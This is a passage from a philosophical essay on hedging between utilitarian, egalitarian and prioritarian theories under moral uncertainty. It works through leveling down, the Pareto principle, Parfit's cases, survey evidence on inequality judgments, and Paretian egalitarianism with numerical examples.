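One can resist the theorem by questioning what its utilities measure. Harsanyi took them to measure how well off people are, and Amartya Sen denied this. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, side with Sen, because the utilities are only one of infinitely many numerical scales that fit a person's ranking of prospects. Suppose that what is best for Ruth under risk is to maximize the expected square root of her welfare. The toss is then worth about 1.58 to her and a sure 4 is worth 2, so the sure outcome is better for her, and likewise for Sam. On that view, the square-root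 prioritarian doesn't go against anyone's interests by choosing the sure outcome. A prioritarian who thinks that a person's interests under risk depend on expected welfare can't use this defense.

The theorem also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose Ruth is 90 percent sure the coin will land in her favor and Sam is 90 percent sure it will land in his. Each expects 9 from the toss and prefers it to (6, 6) for certain. Yet total welfare will be 10 if they toss the coin and 12 if they don't, so even a utilitarian would overrule their shared preference. According to Mongin and Pivato, one can endorse both the ex ante and ex post criteria under risk but not under uncertainty, which is essentially equivalent to the failure of Harsanyi's theorems to extend to uncertainty.

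### Parfit's defense of the Priority View

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) accepts that prioritarians must reject a principle of this kind and argues that they are right to do so. In one of his cases, either Tom is very badly off and Ted very well off, or the reverse, with equal probability. Act X would benefit whichever of them is badly off, while Act Y would give a slightly greater benefit to whichever is well off.

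| Act | If Tom is badly off | If Ted is badly off | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Tom 20, Ted 80 | Tom 80, Ted 20 | 50 |
| Y | Tom 10, Ted 91 | Tom 91, Ted 10 | 50.5 |

Although Y is better for both men in expectation, Parfit thinks we should do X, as we should if we knew which man was badly off. This conflicts with the seemingly plausible claim that we could never be required to do what is worse in expectation for everyone affected. Parfit suggests that this claim appeals to us because of a different one, that we could never be required to do what is actually worse for everyone. X is not actually worse for everyone, because it is certain to be better for the man who is badly off.

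Parfit also argues that the principle is biased toward utilitarianism. Asking what is expectably better for each person amounts to asking what they would choose out of self-interest, given an equal chance of being well or badly off. This test leaves out any impartial reason to reduce inequality or give priority to the worse off, so prioritarians and egalitarians have no reason to accept it. A hedger needs very little egalitarian credence to agree with Parfit about X. A credence above 1/63 is enough if we count only Tom and Ted and set λ to 3 and k to 1.

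The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve give the main reply, using a case with one person. Tom is equally likely to be badly or well off. X would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and Y would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. The prioritarian still favors X. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this ignores the unity of a person. A benefit to Tom in one possible life can compensate for a burden to him in another, but a benefit to Ted cannot. If we did Y and Tom turned out to be badly off, we could tell him that Y had been the better gamble for him.

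Parfit answers that we could tell Tom the same thing in the two-person case, where his prospects are identical. Otsuka does not think this would justify Y there. Otsuka might respond that X is certain to help someone badly off in the two-person case, but has only a one-in-two chance of doing so in the one-person case. Parfit replies that if saving ten lives for certain is better than saving five, then a one-in-two chance of saving ten is better than the same chance of saving five.

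These replies challenge anyone who treats the two cases differently. A utilitarian treats them alike and can offer Tom the same justification in both. Parfit's most persuasive point against the utilitarian, that Y is certain to fail someone who is badly off, holds only when there are two people. When Tom is the only person affected, Y may turn out better for him, and the case for X rests on the Priority View itself.

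The theories a hedger might combine also rank the prospects differently in the one-person case. If we consider only Tom, there are no gaps between people, so the egalitarian theory ranks Y above X, as utilitarianism does, and only credence in prioritarianism favors X. Parfit points out that egalitarians would normally count everyone else too. If one other person is at 50, the expected gap between the two is 30 after X and 40.5 after Y, so an egalitarian with λ = 3 also favors X.

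### Measuring inequality in people's prospects

An egalitarian could avoid the verdict on the coin toss by applying V to expected welfare instead of final welfare. Ruth and Sam each have an expected welfare of 5 under the toss, so it involves no inequality by this measure and scores 10, against 8 for the sure outcome. Utilitarianism gives the same scores, so someone hedging between the two theories would choose the toss at any credence. This change helps only if λ is also low enough to rule out leveling down when outcomes are certain.

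Judging prospects by expected welfare conflicts with dominance across states, the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. When λ is 3, (4, 4) scores 8, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score −20. An egalitarian who judges this way still chooses the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) over a certain (4, 4), knowing that they will rank either result below (4, 4).

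The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve count inequality both in people's prospects and in how people end up. They also consider severe uncertainty, where the evidence does not support precise probabilities, so expected welfare is undefined. Their rule takes a weighted average of a person's expected welfare under the least and most favorable probabilities. Suppose nothing is known about the coin's bias, and the least favorable probability gets a weight of 0.6. The toss is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 to each person, no more than the sure outcome. If the weight is higher, the sure outcome is better for both people, and an ex ante Pareto principle based on these values favors the sure outcome.

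### Nissan-Rozen's argument against hedging

Dominance across states can also conflict with theory unanimity. *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) uses such a conflict as a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. The case has two acts, c and l, two theories and two states of the world, and the conflict depends on how the theories treat risk. The version below adapts the case to Ruth and Sam, with different numbers.

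Act c produces (10, 5) for certain. Act l produces (14, 6) if a fair coin lands heads and (4, 4) if it lands tails. The person has a credence of 1/2 in utilitarianism and 1/2 in an egalitarian theory with λ = 3, and k is 1. Utilitarianism scores a prospect by its expected total. The egalitarian theory gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse of two equally likely outcomes and 1/4 to the better one.

| | Utilitarian score | Egalitarian score | Average |
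|---|---|---|---|
| c, either way: (10, 5) | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| l, heads: (14, 6) | 20 | −4 | 8 |
| l, tails: (4, 4) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| l as a prospect | 14 | −1 | 6.5 |

Both theories rank c above l, by 15 to 14 and by 0 to −1, so theory unanimity requires the person to choose c. But the final outcomes of l have the higher average score whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance across states requires l. The conflict appears only when the person combines the theories, since neither violates dominance here by itself. The ex ante Pareto principle, in its strong form, also favors c, because l lowers Ruth's expected welfare from 10 to 9 and leaves Sam's at 5.

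Dietrich and Jabarian explain how the same credences can support either act. Their Standard Expectationalism averages the theories' scores for the risky option, which favors c. Their Ex-Post Expectationalism averages the theories' scores for final outcomes, which favors l. The two methods always give the same result if every theory scores a prospect by the expected score of its outcomes. If the egalitarian theory scored prospects this way, it would give l a score of 2, the theories would no longer both favor c, and both methods would favor l.

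Nissan-Rozen concludes more broadly from the counterexample that hedging fails because comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues credit Nissan-Rozen with the skeptical argument, discussed earlier, that a ranking of prospects doesn't determine a theory's unit of value. They deny that a theory is only a ranking, and they object that the argument would rule out even the easiest comparisons. For example, two versions of utilitarianism may differ only over whether animals count, and it seems clear that saving a human life matters equally on both.

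If they are right, Nissan-Rozen's diagnosis is mistaken, but the conflict between c and l remains. The example fixes the exchange rate at 1 and does not require that rate to be meaningless. The conflict comes from combining a cautious theory with a person who is neutral about moral risk.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should treat moral and empirical uncertainty alike, partly because people may not know which kind they have. Someone unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be bizarre if the right choice depended on finding out. They take no position on whether caution about risk is rational, but hold that if it is right for empirical uncertainty, it is right for moral uncertainty too.

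Suppose the person applies the same caution to the theories, giving a weight of 3/4 to the lower of the two scores for each outcome. Act c gets 3.75. Act l gets 2 if the coin lands heads and 8 if it lands tails, so it is no longer better than c in both states, and the conflict disappears. But with other scores the conflict can return, even if every theory is equally cautious.

When theories are risk-averse, the standard formula treats uncertainty about which theory is correct differently from uncertainty about outcomes. In an example from Dietrich and Jabarian, a person divides their credence equally between two risk-averse theories. The first option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The second has an even chance of an outcome worth 4 on both theories or one worth 0 on both, and each theory scores this gamble at 1. Both options offer an even chance of 4 or 0,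 but the standard formula scores the first at 2 and the second at 1.

A hedger between distributive theories therefore has to choose how each theory handles risk, as well as p and k. If all the theories take expected values of final outcomes, theory unanimity and dominance across states are compatible, but Harsanyi's theorem then implies that any positive credence in the egalitarian or prioritarian theory leads to some violation of ex ante Pareto. If the egalitarian theory instead measures inequality in expected welfare, it ranks the coin toss above (4, 4), as utilitarianism does. But at p = 1/2, a hedger who averages the theories' scores for final outcomes gives the result of the toss −5 however the coin lands, and gives (4, 4) a score of 8. The hedger must therefore violate either dominance, by tossing the coin, or theory unanimity, by choosing (4, 4).

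## Whether a Pareto violation is a reason to reject the result

A person with equal credence in utilitarianism and the egalitarian theory with λ = 3 ranks B (4, 4) above A (10, 4) when the exchange rate k is 1, even though Ruth has 6 fewer units in B and Sam has no more. Someone surprised by this result can lower their credence in the egalitarian theory, change the rule for combining theories, or accept that B is better. Which response is reasonable depends on what, if anything, is wrong with leveling down.

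### The Slogan and its counterexamples

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection to a principle called the Slogan: one outcome can be worse (or better) than another in some respect only if it is worse (or better) for someone in some respect. B is better for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it is not better than A in any respect. Temkin finds the same thought behind the economists' view that it is irrational to pass up a gain that makes nobody worse off. The Slogan also supports Robert Nozick's argument that third parties cannot complain when fans freely pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, because their own shares have not changed.

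A moderate pluralist egalitarian rejects the Slogan but keeps the strong Pareto principle. Refuting the Slogan therefore removes one argument for strong Pareto without showing that the principle is false.

One of Temkin's counterexamples adapts Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. A generation can use up resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. If they use up the resources, they will be better off, but their children will fare worse than the later children would have. But children conceived at different times are different people. Those born now would not otherwise have existed, so using up the resources is not worse for them. The Slogan therefore implies that using up the resources is in no way worse, which Temkin thinks is surely wrong.

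A defender can limit the Slogan to outcomes in which the same people exist, as Ruth and Sam do in A and B. Temkin's next case meets that condition. In one afterlife, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to what each group deserves. In another, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second afterlife is better for the sinners and worse for nobody, yet Temkin denies that it is a better outcome, and if he is right, strong Pareto is false too.

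John Broome replies that the change is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin doubts that this is true of saints who never learn of the sinners' good fortune, or who are happy for them. But suppose Broome is right and the saints' circumstances also improve by enough to make up for the harm. Then no one is worse off on balance, but the sinners still fare better than the saints, and Temkin still thinks the result is no improvement.

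Temkin also imagines an afterlife with no saints, where sinners fare better than even saints would deserve. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin answers that common views about punishment also include absolute standards, by which a penalty can be excessive for a crime however other people fare.

These cases make it hard to use the Slogan as a premise against equality, but they do not show that equality can outweigh a loss like Ruth's. The sinners have more than they deserve, and nothing in the example suggests that Ruth does, so someone could let desert override the Pareto principle but deny that equality ever does. Temkin would reply that this person needs an argument for treating the two ideals differently, and that repeating the Slogan does not provide one.

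One could also defend the Slogan by taking a broader view of what is good for people. If unfairness is bad for whoever suffers it, the saints' case is not a counterexample. But an egalitarian can then say that being worse off than Ruth is bad for Sam, and that leveling down therefore benefits him in one respect. Temkin concludes that the Slogan, defended this way, no longer counts against equality.

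### Whether the objection has any force of its own

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe*, argues that the leveling-down objection gives no independent reason to reject telic egalitarianism. If we have good reason to think inequality is bad in itself, we should expect leveling down to be better in one respect, and a pluralist can add that it is usually worse overall. If we have no such reason, telic egalitarianism was already implausible.

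O'Neill thinks we have no such reason. On this view, inequality is bad because it produces stigma, domination, servility and loss of self-respect, and caring about equal numbers apart from these effects is "merely arithmetic." Suppose half the members of a class-ridden society are at 150 and half at 100, and everyone then falls to 75. If the fall ended the domination, O'Neill would see something good in it. But suppose the two groups now take turns oppressing each other, and relations are worse than before. A telic egalitarian must still say that the change is an improvement in one way, which O'Neill finds unintelligible. O'Neill thinks the fault lies in the claim that inequality is bad in itself, and that the leveling down objection only draws attention to it.

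Shlomi Segall reaches a more favorable conclusion about the telic view in *Incas and Aliens* (2016). Segall divides the objections to it into two kinds. According to the first, which includes the leveling-down objection, the view is groundless because there is no good reason to think inequality as such is bad. According to the second, the view has implausible implications, such as having to regret that Inca peasants were worse off than we are, or that aliens on another planet might be. Segall argues that both kinds lose much of their force on inspection.

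If the leveling-down objection is that telic egalitarianism has no ground, an egalitarian can answer it by giving one. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) appeals to comparative fairness, the idea that it is unfair for people to have worse lives than others when they neither chose nor deserved it. This explains why Temkin does not object to deserved inequalities, and it applies to Ruth and Sam, who are equally deserving. O'Neill could still ask why a difference that nobody caused, and that affects no relationship, should count as unfair. A person's credence in telic egalitarianism should depend largely on how they answer that question.

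O'Neill and Temkin both rely on the pluralist reply that equality is only one value among several. This reply is less helpful to a hedger whose combined ranking puts B above A, because that ranking already includes the value of Ruth's welfare. A hedger with these credences may have to say that blinding everyone would be better, which Temkin denies.

Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians cannot consistently raise the objection. As Temkin restates the argument, anyone attracted to the Slogan should also accept that a change improves an outcome only to the extent that it benefits people. Prioritarians deny this. On the square-root theory, raising Sam from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the value of the outcome and raising Ruth from 10 to 11 adds 0.15, although the two benefits are the same size. Prioritarians, like egalitarians, therefore count some value that is not a benefit to anyone.

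Persson's argument undermines one reason for preferring prioritarianism to egalitarianism, but it still matters to a hedger that the square-root theory never ranks B above A. In *Levelling down revisited*, Lang asks whether revulsion at leveling down is just enthusiasm for the Pareto principle. Lang also notes that leveling down could bring an outcome closer to what many theories of distribution prescribe. Temkin's principle of desert is an example. If the revulsion is just enthusiasm for Pareto, the leveling-down objection applies to any theory that violates strong Pareto, and prioritarianism escapes it.

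### Giving the Pareto principle a credence of its own

The strong Pareto principle is a moral claim, so a person can be more or less confident in it. In the example, utilitarianism implies the principle and the egalitarian theory with λ = 3 contradicts it, so someone with a credence of 1/2 in each theory has a credence of 1/2 in the principle. Hedging between the theories already takes that credence into account, so an additional penalty for violating the principle would count it twice.

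To add anything new, the principle would have to belong to a separate theory with its own share of credence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in the egalitarian theory, 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in a Pareto theory that subtracts 12 points from an option that is worse for someone than the alternative and better for nobody. Each unit Ruth loses raises the combined score of the first two theories by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4, or 0.6. The Pareto theory subtracts 12 × 0.1, or 1.2, however many units she loses. The person would refuse to lower Ruth from 10 to 9, from 9 to 8, and so on down to 4, because the penalty outweighs the gain at each step. But they would lower her from 10 to 4 in a single step, which adds 3.6 and subtracts only 1.2, so their preferences form a cycle.

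The cycle disappears if the Pareto theory gives each outcome a score that rises with every gain, such as c times total welfare. This is an amplified version of utilitarianism. If p is the credence in the egalitarian theory, 0.1 the credence in the Pareto theory and 0.9 − p the credence in ordinary utilitarianism, the mixture favors lowering Ruth when

2p > (0.9 − p) + 0.1c

which simplifies to p > 0.3 + c/30.

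| Stakes of the Pareto theory (c) | Credence in egalitarianism needed to favor leveling down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 70% |
| 18 or more | Impossible, since p cannot exceed 90% |

So the principle usually raises the threshold and blocks leveling down only if the stakes are high enough. With c = 18, each unit Ruth loses matters 18 times as much under the Pareto theory as under ordinary utilitarianism. This also makes the hedger less willing to help Sam. They prefer C (6, 6) to A only when p is above 30 percent, compared with 11 percent without the Pareto theory.

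Even c = 18 fails to block leveling down in larger groups if the egalitarian theory adds up the gaps between people. With 101 people, lowering the best-off person by one unit raises the egalitarian score by 299, and the mixture favors doing so once p exceeds 0.9 percent. If the theory instead divides the sum of the gaps by the number of people, the gain is always less than 2, and c = 18 blocks leveling down in a population of any size.

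If the penalty for violating Pareto were infinite, no gain in equality could outweigh it, and a one-in-a-billion credence in the Pareto theory would settle the matter as firmly as near certainty. A hedger who refused to let a tiny credence in the summed-gaps view determine what happens to the best-off person on Earth would probably object to this too.

### Changing the rule

The case for changing the rule is that the hedger cannot justify Ruth's loss to her by pointing to anyone who gains. The hedger's credence in a theory does not give anyone a claim against Ruth. The hedger could therefore first discard any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody than another available option, and then choose the highest-scoring option that remains.

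With p = 0.5 and λ = 3, the combined score is total welfare minus 1.5 times the gap. The options are now A, B and a new one, (3.5, 4.5).

| Available options | Combined scores | Choice with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 4) and B (4, 4) | 5 and 8 | A, because the filter discards B |
| B (4, 4) and (3.5, 4.5) | 8 and 6.5 | B |
| (3.5, 4.5) and A (10, 4) | 6.5 and 5 | (3.5, 4.5) |

The hedger chooses A over B, B over (3.5, 4.5), and (3.5, 4.5) over A. If all three are available, the filter discards B and the hedger chooses (3.5, 4.5). Adding A to a choice between B and (3.5, 4.5) therefore changes the decision to (3.5, 4.5), even though the hedger doesn't choose A.

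The hedger could avoid these cycles by capping the combined weight of equality, pλ, just below 1 when there are two people, however large p and λ become. The hedger would then always rank A above B. But a person who was 40 percent confident in the egalitarian theory would act the same way as one who was certain of it.

Any rule that guarantees strong Pareto has a similar drawback. Suppose a person is sure that strong pluralism is true and unsure only whether λ is 2 or 3. Both versions rank B above A, so theory unanimity requires B. A rule that chooses A overrules every theory the person finds plausible, because of a principle that is false according to all of them. Someone who thinks Ruth's complaint is decisive has a reason to doubt strong pluralism itself, and a lower credence in it would express that doubt more clearly.

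### Lowering the credence or accepting the verdict

The case for accepting the verdict is that it is predictable. The egalitarian theory with λ = 3 ranks B above A by 12 points, and utilitarianism ranks A above B by 6. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely and accepts the exchange rate should therefore expect the mixture to favor B. If they already considered leveling down when they set p at 0.5, lowering p because the mixture levels down would count the same consideration twice.

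Temkin also points out that nearly every ideal has terrible implications if no other ideal limits it. Utility would require torturing an innocent person if this gave tiny benefits to enough others. Justice might forbid falsely imprisoning someone for five minutes to save a million lives. If one repugnant implication were enough to reduce a theory's credence to zero, there would be few theories left to hedge between.

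However, strong pluralism with λ = 3 implies that B is better than A, so nobody can coherently be more confident in the theory than in that implication. Someone who is 95 percent sure that A is better can have a credence of at most 5 percent in the theory. That is far below the threshold of 1/3 for two people, but above the 3.7 percent needed for ten people with summed gaps.

The person could restore coherence either by lowering their credence in the theory or by becoming less sure about A and B. An intuition in favor of A counts against the theory only if people would be more likely to have that intuition if the theory were false. To bring p below 1/3 from 0.5, the intuition must be more than twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, and to bring p below 1/3 from 0.9, more than 18 times as likely. For anyone persuaded by Temkin's saints and sinners case, an intuition that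 rests on the Slogan may not be evidence that strong.

Intuitions about blinding people are even weaker evidence, because they may be about the wrongness of the act. A better test is a case in which a natural disaster turns A into B and nobody does anything wrong. Someone who still feels sure that the change is worse overall has a reason, independent of rights, to doubt strong pluralism.

That reason counts against the size of λ, but not directly against telic egalitarianism. Suppose the person moves their whole 50 percent credence from λ = 3 to λ = 0.9. The combined scores become 11.3 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. They still give a 50 percent chance that inequality is bad in itself, and they still take 4 units from Ruth to give Sam 2, but they no longer level down. Lowering credence in telic egalitarianism as a whole makes sense for someone who agrees with O'Neill that the view has no grounds,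 but someone who merely finds B worse than A can make a smaller revision by moving credence to a moderate version of the theory.

### What people think of gains that harm nobody

Evidence about other people's judgments could affect these credences, especially if the hedger suspects that their intuitions are unusual. Economists have tested whether people accept a related principle, monotonicity, according to which social welfare rises when someone's income rises and nobody's falls. Amiel and Cowell note that it "does not enjoy universal support." Their larger project, *Thinking About Inequality* (1999), used an international questionnaire to see whether students' judgments about inequality and social welfare matched the axioms that economists assume.

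More recently, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, studied which incomes people want to change. They asked online workers to choose between two hypothetical societies, usually of seven people including the worker. In most sessions the worker had the same income and rank in both. The researchers drew the other incomes at random to resemble those in the United States, and a typical society ranged from $10,934 to $188,371.

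All else equal, subjects were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the society with the higher bottom income, and more than 10 points more likely to choose the one with the lower top income. No other fixed position in the distribution affected their choices. The preference for a lower top income appeared in every session, including one in which each choice had a 10 percent chance of determining real payments to other workers, at one ten-thousandth of the amounts shown.

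This partly fits an egalitarian theory that adds up the gaps between people. For seven people and λ = 0.2, an extra unit lowers the score by 0.2 if it goes to the top person but raises it by 0.2 if it goes to the second-highest. The theory also predicts steadily greater concern for each lower position, which Fisman and colleagues did not find. They also did not ask directly about leveling down. The two societies differed in several incomes at once, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of the top income statistically.

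Envy could explain some of the results. Subjects also tended to lower the income of the person directly above them, while the income of the person two places above had little effect. This tendency was equally strong among Democrats and Republicans, whereas the aversion to very high top incomes was stronger among Democrats. The tendency disappeared in the session with real payments and in one that marked each society's average income.

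The philosopher Roger Crisp suspects that concern for comparative fairness comes from envy, which we extend to others through sympathy. Temkin replies that we sympathize with a complaint only if we already think it reasonable. Egalitarians can also condemn the inequality between an ancient clan leader and the leader's followers while knowing that they are better off than the leader was. The experiments can't settle where egalitarian belief comes from, but they make it risky to read every vote against a gain as a moral judgment.

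Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, ran experiments in several countries to test how much a person's position affects their opposition to Pareto gains. In some cases, opposition reached 60 percent. Behind a veil of ignorance, where people do not know which position they will occupy, it fell to 10 percent overall. *The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules* reports a similar contrast in voting experiments. Nearly half of the voters who stood neither to gain nor to lose voted against the Pareto choice, but it won wide support when the procedure included a fair random draw.

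Beckman and colleagues give more weight to the judgments behind the veil, because personal bias cannot affect them. But a self-interested person behind a veil has a reason to accept a gain they might receive themselves. Parfit's complaint that choosing from behind a veil leaves out impartial reasons to reduce inequality also applies here. The 60 percent may therefore overstate principled opposition to Pareto gains, and the 10 percent may understate it. A hedger who set p equal to the share of people opposed would level Ruth down at 60 percent but not at 10 percent.

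All these studies concern money, whereas Ruth's and Sam's numbers stand for welfare. Amiel and Cowell's *Monotonicity and the Pareto Principle* (1993) shows that neither principle implies the other unless individuals are indifferent to how income is distributed. If Sam minds being poorer than Ruth, a raise for Ruth can make him worse off. A respondent who opposes the raise for that reason violates monotonicity but not the Pareto principle.

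Opinion surveys also raise doubts about the egalitarian side of the mixture. The measures of inequality in this literature usually satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality if it does not reverse their positions. In a web experiment with a representative sample of the French population, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, found that up to 60 percent of respondents rejected such transfers. Respondents were more favorable to transfers that promoted solidarity among people with lower incomes. A hedger who lowers their credence in strong Pareto because many people reject monotonicity should, by the same reasoning, lower their credence in the sum of gaps.

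Some of the disagreement may just be confusion. *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-Examined* notes that Amiel and Cowell limited the verbal part of their questionnaire to avoid illogical responses, and accepted the remaining inconsistencies as normal. Such answers can show that a principle is less obvious than economists assumed, which is a reason not to be nearly certain of it. But they give little guidance on whether a credence in strong pluralism should be 5 percent or 40 percent, and the verdict for Ruth and Sam depends on that difference.

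## Egalitarian theories revised to respect the Pareto principle

Leveling down usually enters a combined ranking through a theory that violates the strong Pareto principle. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, but can't accept that B (4, 4) is better than A (10, 4), can therefore revise the egalitarian theory before combining it with others. The revised theory has to rank A above B, but it should still be able to rank C (6, 6) above A, because an egalitarian who never accepted a lower total for more equality would agree with a utilitarian about Ruth and Sam.

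### Counting equality only when it benefits someone

Andrew Mason proposed conditional egalitarianism, on which equality has value only when it benefits someone. Moss (2009), in *Egalitarianism and the Value of Equality*, distinguishes two versions. In one, equality has no intrinsic value but is valuable if some people benefit from it. In the other, equality is valuable for its own sake, but only where at least some people benefit. Both versions suggest that a comparison of two outcomes should count the difference in inequality if the more equal outcome is better for someone, and otherwise consider only total welfare.

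B is no better than A for anyone, so only the totals count, and A beats B by 14 to 8. C is better than A for Sam, so inequality also counts, and with λ = 3, C beats A by 12 to −4. The ranking is C, then A, then B.

The philosopher Nils Holtug denies that this gives egalitarians a plausible escape from the leveling-down objection. A small change to B shows one reason for doubt. If Ruth falls to 4.01 and Sam rises to 4.01, Sam benefits, so inequality counts and the new outcome scores 8.02, compared with −4 for A. On this theory, a gain of 0.01 units for Sam is enough to justify a loss of 5.99 units for Ruth, although a loss of 6 units is unjustified when Sam gains nothing.

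The rule can also produce a cycle. Take the outcome (3.5, 4.5), which has the same total as B and a gap of 1:

- B beats (3.5, 4.5) by 8 to 5. B is more equal and better for Ruth, so inequality counts.
- (3.5, 4.5) beats A by 5 to −4. It is more equal and better for Sam, so inequality counts.
- A beats B by 14 to 8. B is better for nobody, so inequality does not count.

Combining conditional egalitarianism with utilitarianism does not always remove the cycle. Expected choiceworthiness requires one score for each option, but under conditional egalitarianism the value of B's equality depends on which option B is compared with. A hedger could instead average the two theories' verdicts on each pair of options. With k = 1, the result is conditional egalitarianism with an inequality weight of pλ. For λ = 3, the cycle above appears when p is over 0.4. If (3.99, 4.01) replaces (3.5, 4.5), the cycle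 appears when p is just above 1/3. The unrevised mixture begins to favor leveling down at p = 1/3, so the condition replaces a Pareto violation with a cycle at about the same credence.

Moss objects that Mason's proposal leaves the relation between equality and benefit too vague, and prefers to treat equality as part of some other good. Engaging with literature can be part of a good life, whereas food only makes a good life possible. If fairness is good in itself, and fairness partly consists in people with equal claims having equal amounts, then equality is good as a part of fairness. This explains why equality matters, but it doesn't restrict equality's value to cases where someone benefits. If Ruth and Sam had equal claims, B would be fairer than A even though nobody benefits, so an egalitarian who accepted Moss's account would still need a further principle to rule out leveling down.

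### Paretian egalitarianism and the worst-off person

Paretian egalitarians give efficiency explicit priority over equality. One outcome is Pareto superior to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Paretian egalitarians rank the Pareto superior outcome higher and, when neither outcome is Pareto superior, rank the more equal one higher. A is Pareto superior to B. Neither A nor C is Pareto superior to the other, and C is more equal than A, so the ranking is again C, A, B.

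A common variant also ignores who has which welfare level. Neither A nor (4, 5) is Pareto superior to the other, because Ruth is better off in A and Sam is better off in (4, 5). But the variant treats (4, 5) as equally good as (5, 4), which is worse than A for Ruth and no better for Sam, so it ranks A above (4, 5).

For two people, the variant is the same as leximin, the rule that compares the worst-off person in each outcome first and moves to the next worst off only to break a tie. If neither outcome is Pareto superior to the other, even after the two people swap positions, one must have a higher minimum and a lower maximum. That outcome has a smaller gap between the two people, so it is more equal and ranks higher, however much lower its maximum is. A Paretian egalitarian who uses the variant must therefore rank (4.01, 4.01) above (1,000, 4).

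The economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne investigated whether larger populations allow more flexibility. In *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004), they conclude that, under widely accepted assumptions, some forms of the view are incoherent and the rest share leximin's "monomaniacal focus" on the worst-off person. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, reconstructs the central result. It derives maximin, the rule that an outcome is better if its worst-off person is better off, from five assumptions:

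- The principles apply to every logically possible distribution of welfare.
- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- A Pareto superior outcome is better.
- If neither outcome is Pareto superior, even after reassigning welfare levels among people, the more equal one is better.
- A perfectly equal outcome is more equal than any unequal one.

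To see how the derivation works, compare (14, 14, 50) with (9, 15, 15). Maximin favors the first, because 14 is greater than 9.

1. Pick a level between the two minimums, such as 10, and consider (10, 10, 10).
2. (14, 14, 50) is better than (10, 10, 10), because everyone is better off in it.
3. Neither (10, 10, 10) nor (9, 15, 15) is Pareto superior, and the first is perfectly equal, so (10, 10, 10) is better.
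4. Therefore (14, 14, 50) is better than (9, 15, 15).

The same steps work whenever one outcome has a higher minimum than the other. If nobody in the outcome with the lower minimum is above the chosen level, the equal outcome is Pareto superior to that outcome, so step 3 follows from efficiency instead.

Many egalitarians would not welcome this conclusion. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne reject leximin as too extreme because it favors a very small benefit to one badly off person over very large benefits to any number of better-off people.

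### Why the derivation may prove too much

Barrett argues that the five assumptions do not support maximin, because they contradict one another on any reasonable conception of equality. The outcome (9, 15, 15) seems much more equal than (14, 14, 50). If it is, the fourth assumption directly implies that (9, 15, 15) is better, but the derivation showed that it is worse.

Barrett calls the condition behind this conflict Maximin Failure. It holds if there is at least one pair of outcomes in which the outcome with the lower minimum is more equal and neither is Pareto superior to the other after any reassignment. Such a pair is possible with three people but not with two, so the derivation is sound for Ruth and Sam.

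Barrett uses the Pigou–Dalton principle to show that (9, 15, 15) is more equal than (14, 14, 50). On this principle, a transfer from someone worse off to someone better off makes a distribution less equal. Transferring 8 units from the person at 9 to one of the people at 15 gives (1, 15, 23), and transferring 14 units from the remaining person at 15 to the person at 23 gives (1, 1, 37). Adding 13 to everyone's welfare then gives (14, 14, 50), and equal additions don't affect equality on an absolute conception. On a relative conception, smaller transfers lead to (7, 7, 25), and doubling everyone's welfare, which doesn't affect relative equality, gives (14, 14, 50).

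Many respondents in the French experiment rejected Pigou–Dalton transfers, so an opponent might reject this step. Barrett therefore offers the weaker premise that an outcome in which the two worst-off people are equal is not always more equal than one in which they are unequal. Denying this would mean that the gaps among everyone else could never outweigh a tiny gap at the bottom. With this premise in place of Pigou–Dalton, Barrett still derives Maximin Failure for absolute, relative and intermediate conceptions of equality.

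The egalitarian must then give up one of the assumptions. Besides denying Maximin Failure or rejecting the Pareto principle, the egalitarian has three other options that Barrett considers, which are to apply the view only to a limited range of distributions, to allow cycles, or to let total welfare count even when neither outcome is Pareto superior. Limiting the range could work if, for instance, benefiting the worst off always benefited everyone else in the societies under comparison. But it would not help with A and C, because Sam is better off in one and Ruth is better off in the other.

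In the preliminary draft *Paretian Egalitarianism and Transitivity*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2014) accept cycles. They argue that overall value can cycle when it depends on several basic values and some of these don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose one value ranks x above y, another ranks y above z, a third ranks z above x, and each leaves the other two pairs unranked. If an outcome is better than another whenever some value ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, then x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. The paper also points out that few people conclude that majority opinion doesn't matter just because it can cycle.

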